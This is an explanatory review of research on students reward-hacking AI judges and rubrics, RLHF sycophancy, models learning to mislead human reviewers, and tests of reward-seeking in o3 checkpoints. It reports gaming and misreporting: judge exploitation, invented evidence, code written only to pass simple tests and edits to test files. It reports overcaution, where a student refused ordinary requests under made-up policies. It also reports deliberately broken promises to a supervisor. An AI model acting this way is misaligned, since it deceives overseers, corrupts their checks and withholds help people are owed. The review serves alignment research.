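How well a judge could tell right answers from wrong ones before training best predicted how deeply a student could hack it. The judge's size alone wasn't enough to predict this, because three judges of seven or eight billion parameters, from different model families, differed widely in how many more wrong answers they came to accept. A larger size gap between student and judge also didn't delay hacking in one planned comparison. The smaller student faced a judge 6.3 times its size and hacked it 3.5 times sooner than the larger student hacked a judge 4.9 times its size.

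Wang ran 12 pairings with a few runs each, too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Only one judge was smaller than its student, and the two were about equally good at the problems. The results show that a judge larger than its student can still be easy to hack, but they provide little evidence about what happens when a student far surpasses its judge.

### Rubrics for medical and scientific answers

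Developers need AI judges most for open-ended questions, which have no single correct answer to compare against. A common approach is to give the judge a rubric for each question and reward the student for the criteria it meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used this method to train Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, and compared two judges. The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a reference panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of each.

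The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and it had no influence on training. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at which criteria the judge had newly credited and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

With the weaker judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Students with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weaker judge about as much as the original student did.

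The exploitation rate can rise even if the judge isn't getting easier to fool. When a student stops improving, it earns fewer genuine credits, so mistaken ones make up a larger share. But that alone doesn't explain why the weaker judge's scores kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off. The weaker judge's student also got worse on HealthBench, which scores answers to medical conversations against criteria written by doctors. That student's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the stronger judge's student kept nearly all of its gain.

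The judges made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They credited criteria that an answer had only partly met, inferred claims that the answer never made, or accepted statements that were only on the same topic as the criterion. The weaker judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions.

A more accurate judge can't make up for what the rubric leaves out. After the student was trained on medical questions with the stronger judge, the panel of three models preferred its answers to the untrained student's on 85.8% of questions when using the rubric. When the panel judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the untrained student's answers on 78.4% of questions. On a seven-point scale, the trained student's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance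 and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

The rubrics' weighting may explain this. About 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to errors or faults it should avoid. A student could therefore gain marks by adding material, and the student's medical answers were 2.8 times as long after training as before. HealthBench also gives most of its weight to what an answer contains, which may be why it showed an improvement when the panel's overall judgment did not.

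Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against medical and scientific experts. The panel's members scored about 80 out of 100 when their accuracy on passes and fails was averaged. But the experts had marked answers from older models, which had not been trained against a judge. The study also had only one training run for each pair of student and judge.

### Judges that reason before they score

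A judge might be harder to fool if it reasoned before giving a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using gpt-oss-120b as their standard of quality. It scored answers to general user requests from 0 to 9, and the researchers fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 judges on those scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others also learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring. The researchers then trained students with four to eight billion parameters against these judges.

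Students hacked every judge that did not reason. The judge's scores for their answers rose towards 9, while gpt-oss-120b's scores eventually fell. Using larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed the hacking. Giving a 14-billion-parameter judge rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b made it agree with gpt-oss-120b slightly more often but didn't prevent hacking.

With reasoning judges, the scores that gpt-oss-120b gave the students also rose, slowly at first and then much faster after 700 to 1,000 steps. But when the researchers read the answers of a student based on Llama 3.1 8B, they found it refusing to answer. In one example, a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The student replied that platform policy forbade writing text of any kind, added a line marking the end of the response, praised its own refusal, and then made up a policy that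 banned exactly what the user had asked for. The researchers found the same strategy in all 100 or so answers they inspected.

Extra rules in the judging prompt did not stop gpt-oss-120b from rewarding these answers. The answers also fooled GPT-4.1, which was not used in training, on the public benchmark Arena-Hard. GPT-4.1 chose the student's creative writing over Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time, which placed the small student model above Gemini 2.5. A student trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers scored even higher, close to OpenAI's o3 on both creative writing and hard prompts.

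Judges that learn to imitate a stronger model's reasoning may also acquire its blind spots, which could explain why students trained against the small judges also fooled gpt-oss-120b. When Liu and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter judge without showing it gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, it agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost as well as a judge that had seen the reasoning (85.1 compared with 85.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement). But its students learned to fool only the judge, not gpt-oss-120b.

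This complicates a proposal from Kenton and colleagues to use a more powerful judge in place of an answer key when studying open-ended tasks. A drop in the stronger judge's scores can reveal hacking, but a rise doesn't prove that the answers are better. Likewise, if some answers also fooled the panel used by Mahmoud and colleagues, the true rate of exploitation was higher than they reported.

People can provide a more independent check. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter student to predict the next line of everyday conversations. A judge of the same size compared each prediction with what the person had said and scored it on similarity of meaning and completeness. The scores rose throughout training, reaching about 1.8 out of 2 when the student could reason first, compared with 1.4 without reasoning.

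Training made the students worse at predicting people's replies. The average log-probability given to the real replies fell from −3.56 before training to −4.4 for the student without reasoning and −10.2 for the one with it. Two people compared the models' lines with the real ones without knowing which was which. They preferred the untrained model's line in 36.5% of cases, but never preferred a line from either judge-trained student. These students wrote long, over-accommodating replies that could include everything in the real line without sounding like a person. This happened even though the judge was given the real reply, so access to a good answer isn't enough if the scoring rewards the wrong features.

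### Why some students improve anyway

Flawed rewards don't always lead to bad results. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models with three kinds of weak supervision: very few problems, answer keys with many errors, and rewards based on the model's own answers. The results depended largely on what the model could do before reinforcement learning began.

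The researchers measured how many steps the reward took to saturate, meaning that the average training reward first reached 99% of its maximum for the run. Trained on only eight maths problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised for maths took 302 steps to saturate. By then its score on MATH-500, a standard test, had risen by 29.7 percentage points. A three-billion-parameter Llama model, also trained on eight problems, saturated after 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. Neither improved much afterwards. The Llama model had mostly memorised the answers to its eight problems, and its working often did not support the answer it gave.

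The same difference appeared when the answer keys contained errors. The researchers replaced some of the correct answers with the student's own most common wrong answer to the same problem. On maths and science, Qwen models kept improving even when 70% of the answers in the key were wrong, while Llama models got worse once half were wrong. On maths, Llama's training reward barely depended on how many answers were wrong, so the model was learning wrong answers about as easily as right ones.

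Rahman and colleagues found that the Llama model improved under all three kinds of weak supervision after further preparation. They took the version without instruction training, trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, and then fine-tuned it on worked reasoning for 43,500 problems. Fine-tuning on the same problems without the reasoning made little difference in most cases. This fits the idea that weak rewards can draw out an ability the student already has, as Burns and colleagues hoped weak labels would. Existing ability may also explain why the DeepMind student improved before it began to exploit its judge.

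But a judge's blind spot is more dangerous than an error in an answer key. A wrong answer in the key rewards one mistake on one problem, and learning it doesn't help the student on other problems, whereas impersonating a judge can earn approval on any problem. A slow rise in reward is also less reassuring when the reward comes from a judge. It suggested real learning in the experiments with answer keys, but with a judge it could also mean that the student is gradually getting better at persuasion.

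When Rahman and colleagues used the student's own answers to set the reward, most students failed to improve. One method, which rewarded whichever answer the student gave most often to a problem, helped only the Qwen models with specialist maths training. A general Qwen model improved on science at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps as its answers converged on a single response, which earned full reward whether or not it was right.

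## Do models learn to mislead human reviewers in the same way?

An answer that fools an AI judge may not fool a person, as the dialogue experiment by Gandhi and colleagues showed.

Training can teach a student to mislead people only if people prefer some wrong answers to right ones, training amplifies that preference, and the student gets better at making wrong answers convincing. The evidence for these claims is uneven, though discussions often merge them. Several studies show that people prefer some wrong answers. Training amplifies this preference in some settings and weakens it in others. The best-known evidence on whether students learn to make wrong answers more convincing comes from a single disputed experiment.

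### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. They asked crowd-workers without internet access to choose between an answer that agreed convincingly and one that corrected the user and explained why. People usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The reward model used in training Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. When the correction had no explanation, the model scored the agreeing answer higher 95% of the time across all the misconceptions. The researchers deliberately made the test tough by using the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts as each agreeing answer.

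The pattern is weaker in ordinary preference data. Sharma and colleagues also analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose, but no single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

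Agreement is also often correct. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore separated users' claims by whether they were valid. For three datasets, they calculated how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the alternative did, minus how often it agreed less:

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
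|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, people favoured agreement more when the user was right. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions, they favoured agreement most when they were wrong about a moral or personal matter. A language model graded all the answers and matched human verdicts about 92% of the time in validation tests, so small gaps such as −2.3 deserve little weight.

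If most users' claims in a dataset are valid, responses that agree with them are usually correct. A reward model that can't check the claims may then learn to reward agreement itself, even though the data rewarded agreement for good reasons.

### Does training amplify the preference?

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) apply the covariance rule to prompts that contain a false belief. Training adds fewer percentage points of agreement when the student rarely accepts the false belief to begin with. If every agreeing answer scores 0.5 more than every correction, then in the idealised model of training at λ = 1, a student that agreed 50% of the time will agree 62% of the time, and one that agreed 2% of the time will agree 3.3% of the time.

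The gap in scores comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Reward models usually assume that the log-odds of one answer beating another equal the difference between their scores. If that assumption fits people's choices, agreeing answers get a higher average score exactly when their average log-odds of winning are positive. This isn't the same as winning most comparisons. Suppose nine corrections in ten lose to an agreeing answer 60% of the time, but the tenth is so clear that it wins 99% of the time. The average is

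0.9 × log(0.6/0.4) + 0.1 × log(0.01/0.99) ≈ 0.36 − 0.46 = −0.10

Agreement wins most of the comparisons, yet light training would make the student agree less.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favour agreeing with users or correcting them. They took factual questions on which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with the reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Under best-of-n sampling, agreement became more common on those prompts as n grew, and less common on the others. Optimisation therefore amplified the reward model's existing preference, which on most prompts was for correcting the user.

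Sharma and colleagues found similarly mixed effects when they tracked Claude 2 through reinforcement learning. During training, the model more often praised writing the user liked and more often repeated users' mistakes about who had written a poem. But an earlier Claude model repeated such mistakes less often under best-of-n sampling with the same reward model. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so human ratings can't be the only cause.

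Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who asks the question also rates the answers, because someone who holds a misconception may mark down an answer that corrects it. The high Chatbot Arena figure fits this idea, but the three datasets differ in too many other ways for the comparison to test it.

The best-known case in a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because of its sycophancy. According to Shapira and colleagues' summary, OpenAI said that training had given too much weight to short-term preference signals. This explanation supports the amplification claim, but it is a company's diagnosis of its own product, not a controlled comparison. The case also concerns how often the model agreed with people, not how well it could convince them of something false.

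Developers can introduce the same preference through an AI judge's instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. One rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." After 1,000 steps of training on such rubrics, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% when the rubrics favoured the opposite values. At step 10, the gap was 0.3 points. The researchers chose these 20 values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Another 20 values, chosen at random, had effects in both directions.

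The same team measured sycophancy in 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model answered 3,298 messages containing claims that were false, disputed or impossible to verify. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the supposed user raised the rate in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The users were invented, so these figures don't estimate how often models agree inappropriately in real conversations. The wide range across models suggests that a high rate of sycophancy is avoidable, but the test can't show which differences in training account for that range.

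### Does training make wrong answers more convincing?

A student may agree with people more often without becoming more persuasive. To measure persuasion, researchers need to check whether people accept more of the student's wrong answers after training. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this for reading comprehension and programming.

In the reading task, a student based on Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it against one of two reward models, one built from people's judgments of similar arguments and the other from general Chatbot Arena preferences. Then 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with access to the passage.

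In the programming task, the student model was based on DeepSeek-Coder 7B. People in a pilot study checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the student model earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests available. The human reviewers were ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The full set of tests, about 34 per problem, determined whether a program was correct.

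| Task and reward | Change in approval | Reviewers' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The students' accuracy barely improved. Wen and colleagues calculated the false-positive rates only on questions that the student got wrong both before and after training, so the increases can't be due to a change in which questions it got wrong. Reviewers spent at least as much time on the trained students' work as on the untrained students' work. In the reading task, the trained students invented more plausible evidence and contradicted themselves less. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose and reviewers' false-positive rate increased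 much less.

### A disputed training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems with the reading task. The code cut the passages so short during training that, according to GPT-4o, about 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could not assess whether an argument was true to it. The original paper's summary of its training data lists one reward model's inputs without the passage, but the paper never discusses the consequences.

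Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. Their trained students gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They then gave the full passage to both the student and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, and had the student reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from about 49% to 72%.

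In a further run, they kept the newer model and the other small changes but cut and hid the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as reward rose. This counts against their conclusion that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking, because the hacking disappeared while the text was still missing. But they counted only a fall in accuracy as reward hacking, so this run doesn't rule out that the model learned to seek approval while its accuracy stayed flat.

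They reran only the version with general preferences, and without human reviewers. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has already happened in products optimised on feedback from users. But they doubt how much the experiment can reveal about standard training on annotators' ratings.

The original authors replied that the reviewer's limitations were part of the design. They argued that people with only a few minutes can't check a long passage either, and that common training software also cuts off long inputs. They had not prompted the student to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so.

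The reply is reasonable about the reviewer, since the experiment was meant to study weak supervision, although the human reviewers at least had the passage. It is less persuasive about the student, because a student that can't find the right answer has almost no way to increase its reward except by sounding more convincing. The reading task shows that people can become easier to fool when training leaves a student little else to learn. It doesn't show that a student able to learn to answer correctly would learn to mislead people instead.

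The programming result holds up better. Chandna and colleagues found that the training code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. But most descriptions were complete, and a correct program could still earn full reward. They did not rerun this training, but said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

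Training rewarded the programming student for passing simple tests, and many of its wrong programs then passed the simple tests that reviewers wrote. One wrong program passed all four of a reviewer's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. After training, the student's wrong programs were also more tangled, with fewer separate functions, so reviewers relied more on testing and less on reading the code. The student had learned to avoid the kinds of failure that people check for, which is a form of misleading them even though it involves no persuasive argument.

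This evidence is limited. The reward came from a rule that imitated human checks rather than from a model trained on human preferences. The rule's verdicts correlated with people's at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people, so it was a fair substitute for these reviewers. Nine of the ten reviewers made more mistakes after the model was trained, but with so few people the increase was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

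## When does a learned habit become an aim at approval?

Suppose two student models both write long answers because long answers scored well in training. The first does so out of habit, because training made long answers more probable without the model inferring why. The second has inferred that its grader prefers long answers and writes them for that reason. The two can give identical answers throughout training. If both then receive information that the grader now prefers short answers, the second switches at once, while the first keeps writing long answers until further training changes it.

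The calculating student is reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. In the paper, "grader" can mean a reward model in training, the scorer of a test, or a monitor that watches a model in use.

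Much of the approval-seeking in earlier experiments does not require such beliefs. Training makes a lone curly bracket more common if the judge accepts it, whatever the student believes. The DeepMind student that wrote "Easy win" after a wrong solution is harder to classify. Its comments mention the judge, but training could have reinforced them just as it did the bracket. Whether the student was aiming at the judge's approval depends on what it would have written if it had believed the judge disliked such comments.

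### Does training on reward make a model want reward?

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that a learned habit need not become an aim at approval. Reward is a number that the training program uses to adjust the model's weights, strengthening whatever computation led to the rewarded action. If a model earns reward for correct sums, training strengthens the steps that produced them, such as carrying digits. The model does not need to have a concept of reward, let alone value it, for this to happen. *Physics of RL*, a post from early 2026 that models how reward-seeking might arise, gives the extreme example of a model that could memorise a table of good actions for every training task.

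Turner's argument shows that reward-seeking isn't inevitable, but not that it is unlikely. A model that predicts what the grader will check can use this strategy on maths, programming and essays alike, including tasks for which it has no useful habits. Training also can't penalise the strategy as long as the model predicts the grader's preferences correctly. *Physics of RL* adds the conditions that the model is intelligent enough, that the reward can be inferred, and that the developers don't penalise the extra thinking.

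Some models do reason this way. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, and a stray block of text mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones. A late checkpoint (a saved copy from partway through training) of OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. Across tests designed to elicit this behaviour, Højmark and colleagues found that two o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at it in 39–42%. They also cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, though a model can be aware of a grader without aiming to please it.

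Such a model might also have aims other than reward. It could seek approval for its own sake, or to avoid changes to some other goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should take several related motives equally seriously, and that their risks differ. For instance, a model might aim to have its behaviour reinforced in training rather than to get a high score. That difference would rarely affect its answers during training, because training reinforces high-scoring behaviour.

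### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show its motives, because the model can act on a belief without stating it, and what it writes often doesn't match what it does. Højmark and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research, therefore changed models' beliefs about the grader and measured whether the models' behaviour changed accordingly.

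The researchers had two reasons for not stating the grader's preference in the prompt, which would have been the obvious method. The preferences they invented were false and often absurd (OpenAI's leadership insisting on a particular kind of loop, for example), so a model reading them in a prompt would probably not believe them. A capable model may also recognise the statement as a test and do whatever it thinks the tester wants. One model described a stated grader preference as a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. Another wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so its apparent loyalty to users was an attempt to win approval.

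They used synthetic document fine-tuning instead. In this method, a language model writes thousands of articles, memos, transcripts and textbook passages as though some claim were true, and researchers fine-tune the model under study on them. They used about 4,600 documents, or ten million tokens, per claim. The documents described what the grader liked but never showed an AI model complying, because the model under study could have imitated such an example.

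A model's response to a single new belief isn't enough to show that it aims at approval. If a model learns that its grader prefers short answers and begins to write them, it may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that users want short answers too. Højmark and colleagues saw this kind of inference in early trials. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style.

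Contrastive synthetic document fine-tuning deals with this by giving the grader and another party opposite preferences. The researchers train one copy of the model on those documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. In the example of the long answers, three kinds of student would respond as follows:

| Why the student writes as it does | Grader likes long answers, users like short | Grader likes short answers, users like long |
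|---|---|---|
| Habit | Long | Long |
| To please the grader | Long | Short |
| To please users | Short | Long |

The grader gap is the share of long answers in the first condition minus the share in the second. It is zero for the habitual student, +100 percentage points for the student that aims at the grader, and −100 for the one that aims at users.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to three Python style choices with no right answer, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a comprehension, which is a single compact expression. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional EU regulation that they expected to carry little weight.

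To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, each to please a different known party. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. The version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points when the documents set the grader against users. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's existing lean towards the grader. Training did move the model towards users, so changes in the gap are better evidence than its absolute size.

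### Broken promises

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run that trained o3 for capability. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

On average across 14 sets of tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader on coding style more than earlier ones did, whether the opposing party was users, the leadership or EU law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the gap changed much less. If later checkpoints had simply become more obedient to any party in the documents, those gaps should have grown too. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on longer programming exercises and tasks involving an ethical dilemma.

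The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. In the test, the model needed a file-editing tool to finish a programming task, but it could get access to the tool only by promising a supervisor never to use it. The table shows the share of attempts in which the model made the promise and then broke it.

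| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Højmark and colleagues usually compare odds, the share of broken promises divided by the share of kept ones, because percentages near 0 or 100 have little room to move. The late checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise were about 68 times as high when it believed the grader rewarded completion, compared with only about twice as high for the earlier checkpoint.

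The late checkpoint already broke promises at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so they did not teach it to do so. It largely stopped after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. Both sets of documents made the earlier checkpoint break fewer promises than before, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. In a second test, which tempted the model to falsify compliance reports, the gap was again small early in training and large later.

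Each rate comes from a single fine-tuned copy, but chance differences between copies are unlikely to explain a 78-point gap. When the researchers repeated one coding-style setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates fell within four points of each other. But the repeats shared most of their documents, so the true variation may be somewhat larger.

In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader ran tests, and that keeping its word would make those tests fail. It described its plan as "explicit deception", made the promise and broke it. The researchers chose this transcript because it was striking, so it doesn't show how often the model reasoned this way.

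### Models that had learned to cheat

Reward hacking and reward-seeking can occur separately. A short account of the study by the same team, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives the example of a model that always skips difficult software tests because of a narrow habit, without thinking about reward. A reward-seeker, however, can behave well if it believes good behaviour scores well.

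Højmark and colleagues tested whether the two go together in practice, using two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks. Both had learned to pass by editing the test files. The documents about the grader's style preferences never mentioned this trick, so learning the trick alone should not have made a model respond more strongly to them.

In gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap on list style rose from 33 points before the reward-hacking training to 86 points after it. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, it rose only from 2 to 15. These figures fit Redwood's earlier impression that gpt-oss-120b absorbed the training more deeply. The 33-point gap comes from the finished model that OpenAI released. In related earlier work, Anthropic deliberately trained a model to act on what it believed reward models prefer.

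The rise during ordinary reinforcement learning may not be general. In December 2026, vigji reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* a failure to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. This was one person's course project, and Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret. They had needed many adjustments before their own documents reliably affected behaviour, so a null result could mean that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents didn't work. Still, the evidence for a rise comes from one run of one model family, and the only attempt to find it elsewhere failed.

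### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

A habit that suits one kind of task may be useless on another, whereas thinking about the grader can help on both. *Physics of RL* turns this idea into a small mathematical model. It sorts a student's attempts at a task into those in which the student reasons about reward and those in which it doesn't. If p is the share of reward-seeking attempts, R their average reward and L the average reward of the others, then

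average reward = p × R + (1 − p) × L

L measures what the post calls local skill, meaning habits that work in one training environment (a kind of task with its own scoring) but may not carry over to others. The skill gap is R − L. By the covariance rule, p grows at the rate p × (1 − p) × (R − L), so each unit of training multiplies the odds of reward-seeking by e^(R − L).

Suppose 1% of a student's attempts are reward-seeking, and these earn an average of 0.6 while the others earn 0.4. Over ten units of training, the student's local skill improves and the average for the other attempts rises steadily to 0.6, which closes the gap. The gap averages 0.1, so the odds of reward-seeking grow by a factor of e^(10 × 0.1), or about 2.7. At the end of training, 2.7% of attempts are reward-seeking, because the student became good at the task before it had much reason to think about the grader.

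Now suppose that the student trains in several such environments at once, with ten units of training in each. Reward-seeking carries over fully from one environment to another, but local skills don't carry over at all. Each environment multiplies the odds by another 2.7:

| Environments | Reward-seeking attempts after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 10 | 99.6% |

Part of this increase comes from extra training, since ten environments receive ten times as much in total as one. If ten environments share the original ten units of training, reward-seeking reaches 6.3%, still more than double the figure for one environment, because the student gets too little practice in any one environment for its local skills to catch up.

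The result depends on reward-seeking carrying over between environments more fully than local skills do. If both carried over equally, the gap would close in all the environments together, and adding more environments would make no difference. A commenter on the post pointed out that arithmetic also generalises widely and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training may therefore favour general competence as much as it favours thinking about graders.

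*Physics of RL* uses a more detailed model than this example, in which both kinds of skill improve with use. Reward-seeking can therefore win even without an initial advantage if the student gets better at it quickly enough. In simulations, the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more environments it needed to become dominant. The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic. One is that local skill, which the student gains without thinking about reward, doesn't help when it does think about reward. But knowing that a grader wants a valid proof is of little use to a student that can't write one. If local skill also improved the reward-seeking attempts, the gap would last longer and reward-seeking would spread more easily. If thinking about the grader added little to that skill and the answers took more effort to produce, training might not favour reward-seeking at all.

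Most arguments about why traits spread during training are still qualitative. In December 2026, Apollo Research and collaborators from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework they designed partly so that researchers could compare and test these arguments with measurements.

The starting point matters too. If only 0.01% of attempts had been reward-seeking at first, the five environments in the example would have raised the share to 1.5% instead of 60%. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* likewise argues that what a model learns can depend heavily on the strategies it explores first. The same reinforcement learning could therefore give two models different motives, which might be one reason o3 and Olmo 3 gave different results.

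A weak reviewer probably makes reward-seeking more likely. When the reviewer accepts only correct answers, a student that thinks about the reviewer gains little over one that thinks about the problem. If the reviewer also accepts persuasive mistakes, thinking about the reviewer helps the student win approval on exactly the problems it can't solve, and this widens the skill gap.

### Other explanations for the broken promises

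The promise test gives the model conflicting instructions, because it must finish a task while its supervisor forbids the tool it needs. A model that breaks its promise might simply put the task first. This could explain why the late checkpoint broke so many promises before it read any documents, but it can't by itself explain the 78-point gap, because the instructions were the same in both conditions. Unclear instructions may still make the grader more influential, because a model that can't tell what its instructions require has more reason to look for other clues. Højmark and colleagues suspect that models think more about grading in ambiguous situations.

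Another possibility is that the model follows the grader because it thinks its developers want it to. OpenAI builds the graders, so their verdicts are reasonable evidence of what OpenAI wants. The documents were meant to rule this out by stating that the leadership wanted the opposite. That works only if the model believes and remembers what they say about both the grader and the leadership. In a published transcript about quotation marks, the late checkpoint recalled the grader's preference but not the leadership's, so it had not chosen the grader over its developers.

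The researchers matched the documents for length, number and tone, and all the checkpoints read the same ones, so differences between the documents can't explain why the gap grew during training. However, reinforcement learning on programming tasks could have made facts about graders easier to recall during such tasks. Højmark and colleagues considered several explanations of this kind, including better absorption of the documents and longer reasoning, and concluded that none adequately explained the growth.

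Even if recall explained part of the gap, the behaviour would still fit their definition of reward-seeking, because it would depend on beliefs about the grader. But it would be a less worrying kind, since a model that acts on the only preference it remembers might obey its developers if reminded what they want. The transcript of the broken promise is more worrying because the model remembered what the leadership wanted and acted against it. We can't tell from the gap alone how much of the behaviour was of each kind.

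### What cheating rates can show about motive

Developers and outside evaluators usually count how often a model visibly cheats. In June 2026, for example, the evaluator METR detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested. A high rate shows that a model exploits its tests, but not whether it does so from habit or to please a grader.

A falling rate in newer models is just as hard to interpret. Suppose a developer starts to penalise edits to test files, and two models both cut such edits from 20% of tasks to 1%. The first has lost the habit, while the second has learned that graders now check for these edits. If both models then came to believe, from documents, that graders had stopped checking but users still objected, the first would stay near 1%, but the second might return to 20%. The second might also have switched to a kind of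 cheating that the evaluator can't detect, in which case the 1% would be misleading.

The promise test shows how a low rate can mislead. When the late o3 checkpoint believed its grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise 9% of the time, compared with 24% for the earlier checkpoint under the same belief. Judged on that condition alone, the late checkpoint would have seemed more honest.

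## How can real improvement be told from a better-received answer?

Suppose a student model answers 100 questions before training and 100 similar ones afterwards. An answer key that the reviewer never sees gives these results:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 55 |
| Right answers accepted | 54 | 54 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 12 of 40 | 36 of 45 |
| Approval | 66% | 90% |
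| False-positive rate | 30% | 80% |
| Matthews correlation | 0.62 | 0.30 |

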